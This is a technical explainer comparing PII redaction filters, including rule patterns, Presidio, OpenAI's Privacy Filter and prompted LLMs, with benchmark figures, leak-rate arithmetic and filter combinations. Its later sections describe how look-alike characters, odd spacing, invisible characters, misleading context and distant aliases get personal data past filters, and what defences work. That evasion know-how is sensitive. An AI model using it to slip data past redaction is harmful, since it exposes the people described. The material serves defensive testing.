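Repeatability matters when someone challenges a redaction and the publisher has to show how it was made. A rule gives the same result on every run, and the publisher can point to the line of code responsible. Anthropic's sample sets the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's word choice, to zero. This removes most of the variation, but hosted models can still give slightly different answers to the same prompt. The sample also names a dated version of Claude, and once Anthropic retires that version, nobody outside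 the company can repeat the run.

The designs differ most in speed. On short CVs, Yashwant and colleagues measured a median of 0.20 milliseconds for rules and 37.59 for Presidio. OpenAI's example run of Privacy Filter took 65.1 milliseconds for a seven-word sentence, on unspecified hardware. Yashwant and colleagues also report a median of 9,120 milliseconds per language model call, though those calls were not for redaction. At these speeds, processing a million documents one after another would take a little over three minutes with rules, about ten hours with Presidio and 106 days with a language model.

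Operators can run many calls at once, so their limit is more likely to be money. Staab and colleagues put the cost of their loop with GPT-4 at just under $0.035 per comment per round. At that rate, five rounds on a million comments would have cost up to $175,000, although smaller models are cheaper.

Many filters therefore combine designs. Yashwant and colleagues recommend using rules for everything with a fixed format and spaCy's model only for names, which cuts the median processing time to 13.48 milliseconds. An operator could add a language model, run on its own machines, for the few documents that need more careful reading. Staab and colleagues found that one such model, Llama 3.1 70B, came close to GPT-4 in their anonymisation loop.

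## How much each kind of filter misses on ordinary text

The evidence for combining rules with spaCy's name model comes from Yashwant and colleagues' test of four filters on 100 synthetic CVs. The CVs contained 900 sensitive items and 600 job-related terms that had to stay. Rules alone caught 800 of the sensitive items (88.9%), while Presidio and two hybrids of rules and the name model caught all 900. None of the four masked any job-related terms.

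The rule-based filter missed 100 items, all of them names of referees, which match no pattern. Each CV listed one referee, so the filter had a leak rate of 100% despite a recall of 88.9%.

The other three filters' perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The script that generated the CVs drew the referees from a list of five names, so the test shows that spaCy's model can recognise those five. The researchers had also corrected some of the model's mistakes on this kind of CV before the test. They expect all four filters to miss some items in real text.

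Presidio did much worse on students' essays for an online course. In *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data*, Ji, Shen and colleagues ran it with the same spaCy model on 13,613 essays containing about 2,900 names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and personal web addresses. It caught 71% of them, and 85% of what it masked was harmless.

Part of the fall in recall comes from stricter scoring. Ji and colleagues counted an item as found only if the filter marked exactly the right characters, so masking a name plus one extra word counted as a miss. Under Yashwant and colleagues' scoring, an item was missed only if it was still readable.

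The essays were also harder to filter. They mention famous people, whom the annotators had not marked as sensitive, but Presidio masked Jesus, Mary and Joseph in one essay. It also masked strings such as "menu.Keep", which looked like web addresses because the space between two sentences was missing.

Ji and colleagues tested more filters on the essays, and then on 250 chats between teachers and students to which they had added made-up names. In this table Presidio uses a stronger spaCy model, which raised its recall on the essays to 84%.

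| Filter | Recall, essays | Precision, essays | Recall, chats | Precision, chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 84% | 21% | 94% | 36% |
| Azure AI Language | 92% | 25% | 82% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted with examples | 78% | 66% | 99% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tuned on essays | 96% | 60% | 79% | 99.8% |

The tuned model had the highest recall on the essays and the lowest on the chats. Further training on ten chat transcripts raised its recall on chats to about 99%. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, so its scores are outdated, but an operator could still choose the wrong new filter by relying on its score on someone else's documents.

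### Hospital records

The closest thing to a direct comparison for hospitals is *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians marked 17,496 sensitive words in 3,650 radiology and pathology records from a British hospital group. The first row of the table compares one clinician's marks with another's.

| Filter | Recall | Precision |
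|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Azure de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted with ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| AnonCAT, tuned on the hospitals' records | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted with five examples | 99.0% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 8B had a higher recall than the clinician because it masked so much, including diagnoses and symptoms. The study used 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

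AnonCAT is a specialist model for health records. Before tuning, it caught only 24% of phone numbers because it didn't recognize the formats of the hospitals' internal extensions and pager numbers. Training on 365 labelled examples raised this to 99%, but recall for names fell from 98% to 79%. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost some of its earlier learning. A hospital that tested the tuned model only on phone numbers would have missed the drop in recall for names.

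GPT-4's F1 also varied with the type of record. It was 0.95 on general pathology reports, which follow a template, and 0.67 on reports of bone and joint X-rays. Radiologists write the X-ray reports more freely and use fracture names that include people's names, such as Colles' fracture.

Azure's recall for names was 97.6%, but we can learn almost nothing about patient names from this figure, because 6,870 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to staff and only 31 to patients. Azure missed roughly 166 names, so its recall could have been this high even if it had missed all 31 patient names.

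### From missed items to leaking documents

A single missed identifier can expose a patient, so a hospital needs to know how many of its notes still contain one. Suppose a filter catches each item with probability r, and a miss on one item doesn't make a miss on another more or less likely. It then catches all n items in a document with probability rⁿ, which gives

leak rate = 1 − rⁿ

If misses are independent, a filter with 98% recall has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, chance of missing at least one of 20 sensitive items. The table gives this leak rate for other values.

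| Recall per item | 2 items per document | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 98% | 4% | 33% | 87% |
| 99% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

A filter needs a recall of about 99.95% to leak in fewer than 1% of documents with 20 items to redact in each. None of the filters above came close to this recall on real text.

We can check the formula against a French study that measured recall both ways. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to mask identifiers in notes from Bordeaux University Hospital's emergency department. They tested the models on 3,000 randomly chosen notes, 935 of which contained identifiers (1,919 in total).

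The best model, Mistral 7B, caught 96.25% of the identifiers. It left at least one identifier in 63 of the notes that contained any, a leak rate of 6.7%. Those notes had about two identifiers each, for which the formula gives a leak rate of 7.4%. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8×7B left identifiers in 31% and 36% of the same notes. All three models came out in 2023, and current models of that size may do better.

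The formula's estimate is far too low for the synthetic CVs. Each CV has nine items and the rules had a recall of 88.9%, so the formula predicts that they would miss at least one item in 65% of the CVs. The true figure was 100%, because the rules missed exactly one item in every CV. When misses cluster in a few documents, the formula's estimate is too high.

In the Bordeaux leaks, 44 of the 63 notes still contained a place, usually the name of a health or social service facility. Abbreviations accounted for 15 of those 44 missed places. Another 14 notes contained a date, and only four contained a person's name, three of which were doctors' names. Dorémus and colleagues count a note with a hospital's abbreviation the same as a note with a patient's name, although the second is usually much worse for the patient.

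### Why one filter scored 0.96 and 0.58

OpenAI's Privacy Filter has an F1 of 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, a collection of synthetic texts in six languages, and a score of 0.58 on another benchmark. On PII-Masking-300k, OpenAI measured a token-level recall of 98% and precision of 94%. The F1 rose to 0.97 after OpenAI corrected the labels. OpenAI excluded labels that had no counterpart among the filter's eight categories, so these results do not count misses of information the filter was not designed to find.

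Other models also do well on this kind of text. Garza and colleagues used data from the same developer, AI4Privacy, and measured a recall of 98.2% for a small token classifier and 98.1% for DeepSeek-Q1, a tuned language model. GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3, which were given similar redacted examples with each text but were not tuned, reached 90.0% and 86.0%. These models are old now, and GPT-4 and o3 may have scored lower mainly because they had less chance to learn what the dataset counts as sensitive.

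A third dataset, SPY, shows how much such labelling rules can matter. It contains synthetic legal questions and medical consultations, and its labels cover only the person asking. If that person names a sister, masking her name counts as an error. Privacy Filter's F1 on SPY was 0.545, counted in the same way as the 0.96. After OpenAI trained it on a tenth of SPY's training data, the F1 rose to 0.96, so the filter could evidently handle the text once it had learned the dataset's rules.

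The score of 0.58 comes from RedactionBench, the set of 200 documents that Brynjólfsson and colleagues labelled by hand. About half are based on real documents, such as tax forms, leases and discharge summaries. The rest are synthetic and include e-mails, program code and server logs. The documents are up to ten pages long and have a median of 108 annotations, compared with a median of three in one of AI4Privacy's datasets. Privacy Filter scored 0.78 on legal documents but 0.23 on logs.

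RedactionBench also has its own measure, the R-Score. Its annotators divided sensitive items into mandatory ones, which a filter should always remove, and contextual ones, which may or may not be sensitive depending on who will read the document. The formula is

R-Score = mandatory items covered ÷ (number of mandatory items + contextual penalties + false-positive penalties)

A filter earns partial credit for masking part of a mandatory item. It can mask a contextual item completely or leave it alone without penalty, but it loses points for masking only part of one. Each stretch of harmless text it masks adds 1 to the denominator, or 2 if the stretch covers the whole gap between two items.

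Suppose the annotators of Okafor's message had marked the name, the password and the phone number as mandatory and "Skerry Island" as contextual. A filter masks the name and the phone number but misses the password. It also masks "Skerry" without "Island", and the harmless word "billing". It has covered two of three mandatory items, with a penalty of 0.5 for the half-masked island and 1 for "billing":

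R-Score = 2 ÷ (3 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.44

If the filter had masked all of "Skerry Island" or none of it, the score would have been 2 ÷ 4, or 0.50. An F1 calculated without the island would be 0.67 for the same output.

The two measures are therefore on different scales, so subtracting 0.58 from 0.96 is meaningless. They can be compared roughly in the simplest case, where a filter always masks whole items and each false positive has a penalty of 1. The R-Score is then F1 ÷ (2 − F1), which turns an F1 of 0.96 into 0.92. The difference in formulas therefore accounts for only a little of the gap between the two scores. Most of it must come from the harder documents, the different labels, and masks that don't fit the items exactly.

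Comparisons within RedactionBench are safer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 35 model entries (0.71), followed by GPT-5.4 (0.66). Privacy Filter scored 0.58, close to two much larger models, Qwen3.5 (0.59) and GLM-5.1 (0.56), and well ahead of the best GLiNER model (0.47). GLM-5.1's average includes scores of zero on at least a fifth of the documents. The 35 entries include no rule-based pipeline, so these results don't measure how far Presidio would fall behind.

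### What people would redact

Even people don't get a perfect R-Score. Brynjólfsson and colleagues asked 85 American graduates to redact passages of up to 25 lines. Their majority decisions, taken character by character, scored 0.77. On the same documents, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Privacy Filter scored 0.64.

The participants redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless stretches alone, but they redacted only 47.7% of the contextual items. That last figure is an average over participants who differed widely, with some redacting nearly every contextual item and others hardly any. Two participants disagreed about the same contextual item 33% of the time, compared with 18% for a mandatory one.

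Many participants started with passages that already had some redactions, so the 89.4% does not cleanly measure what people find unaided. The split over contextual items matters more for anyone testing a filter. Whether "Skerry Island" counts as a miss depends on the operator's policy, so two reasonable operators could report quite different recall for the same filter on the same text.

### Names and languages

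A filter's average recall can also hide large differences between people. Ji and colleagues grouped the student names in their essays by likely region of origin and measured recall for each group.

| Filter | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 90.9% | 90.2% | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| Azure AI Language | 97.6% | 95.9% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tuned on essays | 97.9% | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.5% |

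At these rates, Presidio would be about two and a half times as likely to miss Okafor, a Nigerian surname, as a name from the Americas. Miss rates for men's and women's names differed by less than one percentage point for all three filters.

The groups are rough because the researchers used software to guess each student's origin from their surname. The tuned model had trained on essays from the same course, so it had seen a similar mix of names. Its even results show that training can close the gap, but not that language models in general treat all names equally. The gap also matters legally because the draft European guidance on anonymisation requires the protection to work for every individual in a dataset.

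Language makes a larger difference. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on short synthetic sentences in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" comes just before the sensitive value. Recall was 95.6% in English but ranged from 71.5% in Turkish to 82.1% in Korean across 11 other languages, so the filter missed at least four times as much in those languages as in English.

These figures also depend on the design of the test. In a second synthetic test, built to resemble PII-Masking-300k, recall ranged from 80.1% in Hausa to 93.1% in Portuguese. On the short sentences, recall for Portuguese was only 76.0%, so a single figure for the language would mean little without a description of the text.

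*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) compared filters on human-labelled text in seven languages. A purpose-built token classifier reached an F1 of 0.88 for redaction, compared with 0.69 for GLiNER2 and 0.61 for Presidio. It also beat the language models that fit on a single large graphics card, and ran at least 30 times faster than they did.

Some of that lead probably comes from familiarity with the labels. Adding existing collections of human-labelled text to the classifier's training data raised its F1 by ten points on the human-labelled tests and made almost no difference on text labelled by language models. If the collections had mainly taught it to recognise more names, Graehl should have seen some improvement on both kinds of text.

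*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built to separate the effect of language on a filter's failures from the effect of other differences between texts. Its 13,427 records cover 25 languages and nine scripts. They vary in nine properties, including language, length, format and whether the text switches between languages, and cover combinations of any two properties. A tester can therefore check whether a filter has trouble with Hindi in general or mostly with Hindi that has English mixed in.

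Vats and colleagues evaluated five detectors, including Presidio, Privacy Filter and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,000 of the records. This is only about 40 records per language, but the records average 24 labelled items each, so a typical language has nearly a thousand items. The benchmark and its scoring code are public, so operators can run their own filters on it.

### Combining two filters

An operator who isn't satisfied with one filter can add another. Suppose a text contains 1,000 sensitive items, filter A catches 80% of them, filter B catches 95%, and their misses are independent.

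In a parallel combination, the operator masks whatever either filter flags. Filter A misses 200 of 1,000 items and filter B catches 95% of those, which leaves 10. The combined recall is 1 − (0.20 × 0.05), or 99%. But the combination also increases over-redaction, because it masks every harmless word that either filter flags.

In a serial combination, the operator masks an item only if both filters flag it. A catches 800 items and B confirms 95% of those, or 760. The combined recall is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, which is lower than that of either filter alone. Precision usually improves, because the operator masks a harmless word only if both filters wrongly flag it.

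Trying to make a filter more careful can easily produce a serial combination. Ji and colleagues added a second model to check each item that their tuned GPT-4o-mini had flagged in the essays. The prompt instructed it to think carefully before rejecting an item, to avoid leaks. The checker cut the number of wrongly flagged items from 1,817 to 289, but it also rejected 453 real ones. This raised the number of misses from 119 to 572 and lowered recall from 96% to 80%. With a version of the checker that wrote out its reasoning first, recall fell only to 86%.

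This kind of checker cannot raise recall, because it never processes the items that the first filter missed. It suits a researcher who needs readable text and can tolerate some leaks in a closed setting. Before a public release, a second filter is more useful if it searches the whole text again and can only add masks.

The 99% figure for the parallel combination depends on the two filters' misses being independent, and often they aren't. If A also misses everything B misses, adding A gains nothing and recall stays at 95%. This is likely when the same items are hard for both filters to detect, such as the abbreviated hospital names in the Bordeaux notes. Running the same language model twice with slightly different prompts may help even less than running two different models, because both runs can miss the same items.

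Two filters can also tend to miss different items, and then combining them catches more than the formula predicts. If A catches everything that B misses, their combined recall is 100%. The hybrids that Yashwant and colleagues tested worked this way, with patterns catching the phone numbers and spaCy's model catching the referees' names.

The original version of AnonCAT was good at names and bad at phone numbers, and the tuned version was the reverse. If the hospital had run both and masked whatever either one flagged, it would have caught at least 98% of the names and about 99% of the phone numbers, without further training.

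The separate recalls of two filters give only a range for their combined recall, here between 95% and 100%. To find the actual figure, the operator has to run both filters on the same labelled text and count the items that both miss.

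## Unusual formatting and misleading context

Two filters are more likely to miss the same item if someone has written it in an unusual way. Adversarial formatting means writing sensitive content in a form that a filter fails to recognise, whether by design or by accident. Suppose Ruth Okafor adds an e-mail address to her message to the support desk. She could write it and her phone number in any of these forms, and the staff would still understand them:

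| Form | Phone number | E-mail address |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | `020 7946 0182` | `ruth@example.com` |
| Spaced | `0 2 0 7 9 4 6 0 1 8 2` | `r u t h @ e x a m p l e . c o m` |
| Spelled out | `oh two oh, seven nine four six, oh one eight two` | `ruth at example dot com` |
| Look-alikes | `O2O 7946 Ol82` | `ruth＠еxample.com` |
| Split over lines | `020 7946 ⏎ 0182` | `ruth@ ⏎ example.com` |

The ⏎ stands for a line break. The look-alike number has a capital O for each zero and a lowercase L for the one. The look-alike address has a wide @ sign meant for East Asian text, and the first "e" after it is Cyrillic.

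### From characters to tokens

A computer stores each character as a number called a code point. The Latin e (U+0065) and the Cyrillic е (U+0435) look alike, but to a program they are as different as e and z. *Data interference* (2025) calls such characters homoglyphs, which is the usual term.

A pattern works directly on the code points. The support desk might use these two:

`\b020[ -]?[0-9]{4}[ -]?[0-9]{4}\b`

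`[A-Za-z0-9.]+@[A-Za-z0-9.]+\.[A-Za-z]+`

The patterns match only the plain forms in the table. Some of the gaps are easy to close, for example by allowing a line break wherever the first pattern allows a space. Closing others would create false matches. A pattern that allows a space after every digit would also match rows of small figures in a spreadsheet.

Language models receive tokens instead. A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces by fixed rules, then breaks up any piece that isn't in its vocabulary. Privacy Filter's tokenizer is o200k_base, according to Uppala. Its rules appear in docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the source code of a tokenizer library. They cut digits into runs of up to three and keep the letters of a word together, along with one space or symbol before it. Applied to the five forms, they give these pieces (␣ is a space that forms its own piece, and the table leaves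 out spaces attached to words):

| Form | Phone number | E-mail address |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 020 · ␣ · 794 · 6 · ␣ · 018 · 2 | ruth · @example · .com |
| Spaced | 21 pieces, one for each digit and space | 16 pieces, one for each letter and symbol |
| Spelled out | 13 words and commas | ruth · at · example · dot · com |
| Look-alikes | O · 2 · O · ␣ · 794 · 6 · Ol · 82 | ruth · ＠еxample · .com |
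| Split over lines | 020 · ␣ · 794 · 6 · ⏎ · 018 · 2 | ruth · @⏎ · example · .com |

The split phone number differs from the plain one by a single token, so a token classifier has a good chance of recognising it where the pattern fails. The spaced number has three times as many tokens as the plain one and shares few of them. The look-alike address still has three pieces, but the middle one is almost certainly not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer breaks it into fragments that are rare in the model's training data.

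Other tokenizers split numbers differently. Qwen's makes every digit a separate token, so the plain number already has 13 tokens and the spaced version only adds spaces.

Tests on school mathematics problems suggest that inserting foreign characters between letters causes language models more trouble than splitting words into small pieces. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) made every character its own token, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. They also inserted an invisible character after every visible one, which turns "the" into six tokens. The smaller Qwen3-30B fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, and DeepSeek-Reasoner fell from 94.4% to 88.5%. With three invisible characters after each visible one, Qwen3-30B scored 2.2% and DeepSeek-Reasoner 70.6%. These tests measured problem solving, which is a different task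 from finding names in a text.

A large language model can often understand altered text and still fail to mask it. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular chatbots usually replace a look-alike with the ordinary character, although most of them could not identify one version of the digit 7 that people read easily. This replacement can defeat a prompted redactor that lists what to remove. If the model lists the address in Okafor's message with an ordinary @ and e, an exact search for that address finds nothing in the message.

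Models can also have trouble editing individual characters. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could mask certain digits of phone, card and identity numbers and leave the others visible. GPT-5 got the whole text exactly right in 98% of cases, GPT-4 in 59% and the small Qwen-2.5-7B in none. GPT-4 usually masked the right numbers (F1 of 0.92), so many of its errors must have been in which digits it masked. In a similar test, where models had to restore text written with look-alike spellings, the three scored 91%, 79% and 0%. The largest current models can probably do this easily, but an operator who wants to run a small model on its own machines should test it.

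### Privacy Filter on altered text

OpenAI used language models to generate sentences with personal details in awkward forms and ran Privacy Filter on them.

| Alteration | Examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd spacing | 270 | 63.1% | 69.9% |
| Digits as words | 156 | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| Phonetic alphabet ("charlie oscar") | 115 | 69.4% | 27.3% |
| Line breaks | 219 | 81.2% | 45.3% |
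| Swapped symbols, including look-alikes | 247 | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| Emoji for a symbol | 31 | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Very short names ("J. Lin") | 24 | 95.8% | 88.5% |
| Emoji for a word | 46 | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| "At" and "dot" spellings | 85 | 97.6% | 56.1% |

The order of the formats by recall roughly matches how they are split into tokens. Recall is lowest for odd spacing, which breaks up everything the filter could recognise. Addresses written like "Ruth at example dot com" consist of ordinary words in a sequence that is common on the web, and the filter catches nearly all of them.

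The small samples make these results uncertain. If each example contained one item, the 95% margin for odd spacing would be about plus or minus six percentage points, and the result for short names would be a single miss in 24, which is compatible with a true recall from about 80% to 99%. OpenAI also didn't publish results for the same sentences before alteration, so the table can't show how much of each shortfall the formatting caused.

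With some alterations to the text, the larger problem is precision. When the text used the phonetic alphabet, nearly three quarters of what the filter marked was wrong, which OpenAI attributes to words such as "charlie" and "oscar" looking like names. Line breaks have a similar effect. In one example, a LinkedIn address is split over five lines, and the filter marks "marissa" and "carter-1987" as people instead of marking the whole address as a URL.

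That output counts as an error, but it covers the part of the address that identifies someone. An operator who masks every category the same way can ignore wrong labels, so the precision figures may understate the quality of the redacted text for that use. The figures matter more to someone who wants to remove only names and keep other categories, such as web addresses.

### Clues beside the value and far from it

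OpenAI also tested how much the filter depends on a clue such as "my home landline number". The test used 1,200 values with no clue, 1,181 with the clue just before the value and 1,179 with the clue just after it. The table gives the recall.

| Category | Value alone | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Name | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Web address | 83.5% | 94.2% | 87.2% |
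| Account number | 79.7% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Password or other secret | 36.1% | 70.8% | 41.6% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Date | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
| Postal address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

The filter can recognize an e-mail address by its @ sign, so the surrounding words hardly matter. Phone numbers and dates are only strings of digits, and the filter misses most of them when the surrounding words don't indicate what they are. It does badly on postal addresses in every column, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

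OpenAI's comparison of languages reports 95.6% recall for English, apparently on the same 1,181 sentences that produced the 86.3% figure here. The model card doesn't explain the difference. One figure may count tokens and the other whole items.

A clue after the value helps the filter much less than a clue before it, even though the filter can use the words on both sides. This is probably because the filter began as a text-generating model and did not learn to use later words until the last stage of its training.

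These results matter for spreadsheets because, if the support desk exports a column of phone numbers, the heading appears next to only the first one and the rest have almost no context. An operator can repeat the heading in front of every number before running the filter. If the filter performs on the export as it did on OpenAI's sentences, that would raise recall for phone numbers from about 32% to about 92%.

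OpenAI also tested 178 sentences that attach a false, harmless description to a sensitive value, and recall was 68.7%. In one, the writer asks for a rehearsal schedule to be sent to "my personal email address below", and the next sentence introduces the address as a painting title. Some of these cases are debatable. One presents a gift card number as a dice-roll sequence, and a person who saw only that sentence would probably leave the number in too. But a writer who wants to get sensitive material past the filter needs no technical skill to add such a sentence. This trick is milder than putting instructions to the model in the document, because it only misdescribes the value.

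OpenAI's alias test places an accurate clue far from the private data it identifies. A person says early in a conversation that "marigold" will mean their electricity account number. Much later, after unrelated chat, they write that marigold is 7281-0543-98217. Recall fell as the distance between the two statements grew. OpenAI suggests that the training data contained too few references over such distances.

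The filter can also carry context only 128 tokens per layer, so a definition 600 tokens away reaches the number only in the fifth of the eight layers, and one more than 1,024 tokens away never does. The filter may still catch an account number by its shape, as it did for 79.7% of bare account numbers. It is more likely to miss a password defined by a distant alias, because it caught only 36.1% of bare secrets.

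A large language model that receives the whole conversation can connect the definition to the number. But if the operator splits long documents into chunks to save money, and the definition and the number fall in different chunks, the model can't connect them.

### Undoing the alterations

The most direct defence against altered characters is Unicode normalization, which converts different encodings of the same character into one. Two of its four forms, NFC and NFD, handle exact equivalents, such as é stored as one character or as an e plus an accent. The other two, NFKC and NFKD, also replace stylistic variants, so they turn the wide ＠ into an ordinary @. They don't convert the look-alike Cyrillic е to a Latin e, because Unicode treats the two as different letters. They also don't always produce a character that a redaction pattern matches. For example, NFKC turns a non-breaking hyphen into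 another special hyphen (U+2010), which the support desk's phone pattern would still not match.

A map of confusable characters replaces look-alikes such as the Cyrillic е with their listed equivalents. It can't repair the phone number "O2O 7946 Ol82", because O and l are ordinary letters. A map that turned every O into a zero would also turn Okafor into 0kafor. A narrower rule could convert an O only when it appears among digits, but it might damage product codes.

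Filters can also strip invisible characters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects AI-written text with a pipeline that removes all of Unicode's "format characters", including zero-width spaces. A filter that strips only this class would leave in variation selectors, the invisible characters that Zhuo and colleagues used, because Unicode classes them as nonspacing marks. Stripping all nonspacing marks would remove them, but would also delete some Hindi vowel signs.

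Normalization can corrupt text that the filter would otherwise have recognized. A confusables map applied to a Russian name replaces some of its letters with Latin ones and leaves the rest in Cyrillic, so a name detector may miss it. Scanning both the raw and the normalized text and masking whatever either scan finds fixes this, but it roughly doubles the processing and adds some over-redaction. It doesn't help with a phone number written out in words, such as "oh two oh, seven nine four six", because neither version contains any digits.

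The remaining defence is to train the filter on altered examples. Mady and colleagues tested this together with normalization, using a collection of texts, each in its original form and several altered forms. The table shows how much AI-written text their detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Tested on raw text | Tested on normalized text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on normalized text | 79.5% | 94.5% |
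| Trained on raw text | 93.8% | 96.6% |

Normalizing the training data hurt detection because it turned many altered texts back into exact copies of the originals, which deduplication then deleted. In a sample of the collection, this removed 35.4% of the texts. The best detector was trained on raw text and normalized only the text it had to judge.

Normalization raised the detection rate from 11% to 97% for look-alike letters and from 1% to 97% for zero-width spaces, but did nothing for the other ten kinds of alteration. Redaction is a different task, although it faces the same problem of unfamiliar tokens. There is little direct evidence that normalization helps with redaction. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a filter for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, reports that normalization before a pattern check caught sensitive data in two hand-made cases, a credential with look-alike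 letters and a number with split digits.

Training on altered examples can't cover formats that nobody thought to include. OpenAI varied the formats in Privacy Filter's synthetic training data, but the filter still missed over a third of the details with unusual spacing.

### Mapping positions back

A filter that normalizes text still has to mask the original, and character positions may differ between the two versions. Suppose a writer puts an invisible character after each of the 13 characters in "020 7946 0182", so that the original has 26 characters. If the software applies the normalized positions to the original, it masks only the first 13 characters, which cover "020 794". The released text still contains "6 0182".

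To avoid this, the software works in three steps:

1. While normalizing, it records where each new character came from in the original, with a start and an end position. It needs both because one character can become several, as when a single ½ becomes "1/2", and several can become one.
2. The detector marks a span in the normalized text.
3. The software looks up the start of the span's first character and the end of its last, and masks everything between them in the original.

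It can then check that it masked the right text by normalizing that text and comparing the result with what the detector found. If the two differ, it should raise an error.

### The demonstration and the average

A vendor's demonstration makes Privacy Filter look much weaker than the 90.7% recall on swapped symbols suggests. Bischoff, in *5 keystrokes that defeat a privacy filter*, writes for Mimecast, a company that sells e-mail security. He gave the filter this sentence, and it marked both the address and the number:

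> Email me at alice@example.com or call 415-555-0101.

He then replaced a few characters with look-alikes, and the filter marked nothing.

He lists seven changed characters. Only three were in the sensitive values (the "a" of "alice", the @ and one hyphen), and the other four were in "me" and "call". The changes therefore damaged both the phone number and the word "call", which is a clue to the number. OpenAI's tests show how much the filter depends on that clue.

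One sentence cannot establish a failure rate or contradict OpenAI's average. A filter that misses 9.3% of altered items will fail on some sentences. If each new alteration had an independent 9.3% chance of getting through, a writer who tried 25 of them would have a 91% chance of finding at least one that worked. Privacy Filter is free to download, so nobody would notice the attempts.

The average also may not apply to text with more characters swapped, because OpenAI doesn't report how many it swapped in each example. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) gives some idea of how the number matters for a detector of AI-written text. Replacing 5% of the characters with look-alikes let 13% of the texts escape detection. Replacing 20% let 41% escape, and replacing 30% let no more through.

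An operator can reasonably plan around the 90.7% figure for text altered by a bad scan or an odd keyboard. The demonstration is a better guide when a writer is trying to get a customer list past the filter, at least until the operator adds normalization. With NFKC alone, the desk's e-mail pattern would mask "lice@example.com" but leave the Cyrillic "а" in front of it. With a confusables map as well, the pattern would mask the whole address.

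### Rules and models on the same altered text

OpenAI tested only its own filter, so its figures don't show whether rules would have done better or worse. Few studies test both kinds of filter on the same altered text. The most direct comparison is *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026), which tested spaCy's name model, Presidio and a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100 tidy synthetic texts and 560 messy ones with missing punctuation, typing errors, abbreviations, slang or a mixture of languages.

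| Filter | Recall, tidy text | Recall, messy text |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy (names and places only) | 85.3% | 70.6% |
| Presidio | 89.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91.7% | 78.7% |

Presidio and Qwen performed almost equally overall on the messy text, but they missed different kinds of information. Presidio found every US social security number, while Qwen found 92.2%. Qwen found every phone number, while Presidio found 76.3% and failed on numbers with extensions. Presidio also missed e-mail addresses written like "eugenewalker at example dot com", and Privacy Filter did best on this form in OpenAI's tests.

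Qwen's recall understates how much it would have masked. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted an item as found only if its category was right, and Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers or included a city in a longer address. A filter that masks all categories would have covered both. But the scoring was also lenient, because it counted any overlap with the right item as a find, even if part of the item stayed readable.

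Some of Qwen's failures were worse than a wrong label. For 14 of the messy texts, it returned output that the program couldn't read, though a program can detect that and try again. For a chatty sentence containing the name Daniel Singh and an ordinary e-mail address, it returned an empty list. A simple e-mail pattern would have caught the address, which supports the researchers' advice to run rules and models together.

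Zafar and Nowaczyk write that no earlier work had compared all three kinds of filter on the same messy text. Krčo and colleagues come close. They tested Presidio, GPT-4.1 and other tools, and found that the average risk of re-identification rose from 44% to 69% when details were in non-standard form. Neither study tests look-alike or invisible characters separately. *Hardening x402* (2026), which tests a filter for payment messages between AI agents, lists look-alikes, split tokens and encoded text as likely attacks but does not test them.

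An operator can fill this gap with fairly little work. A script can take text that annotators have already labelled, rewrite each sensitive item in the five forms, and record the new positions, so nobody has to label the text again. Running the rules and the model on all five versions would show which forms each misses and which both miss.

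## Failures that raise no error

Such a test finds misses because annotators have marked the right answers in advance. In everyday use, no one has marked them, so the operator has to judge the filter by its output.

If the support desk's phone pattern contains an unclosed bracket, the program can't interpret the pattern and stops with an error message, releasing nothing. If the pattern is valid but Okafor has spelled out her number in words, the program finds no match and passes the text on. It would do the same with a message that contained no phone number, so the operator can't tell the two cases apart. *Data redaction*, the AI company Mistral's documentation for developers who send it logs of prompts and responses, describes the patterns that scrub those logs as "a safety net, not a guarantee".

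Language models can fail silently in more ways than rule-based filters can, because a model that generates text nearly always returns some output. Few studies measure how often each failure happens.

### Answers that aren't a redacted text

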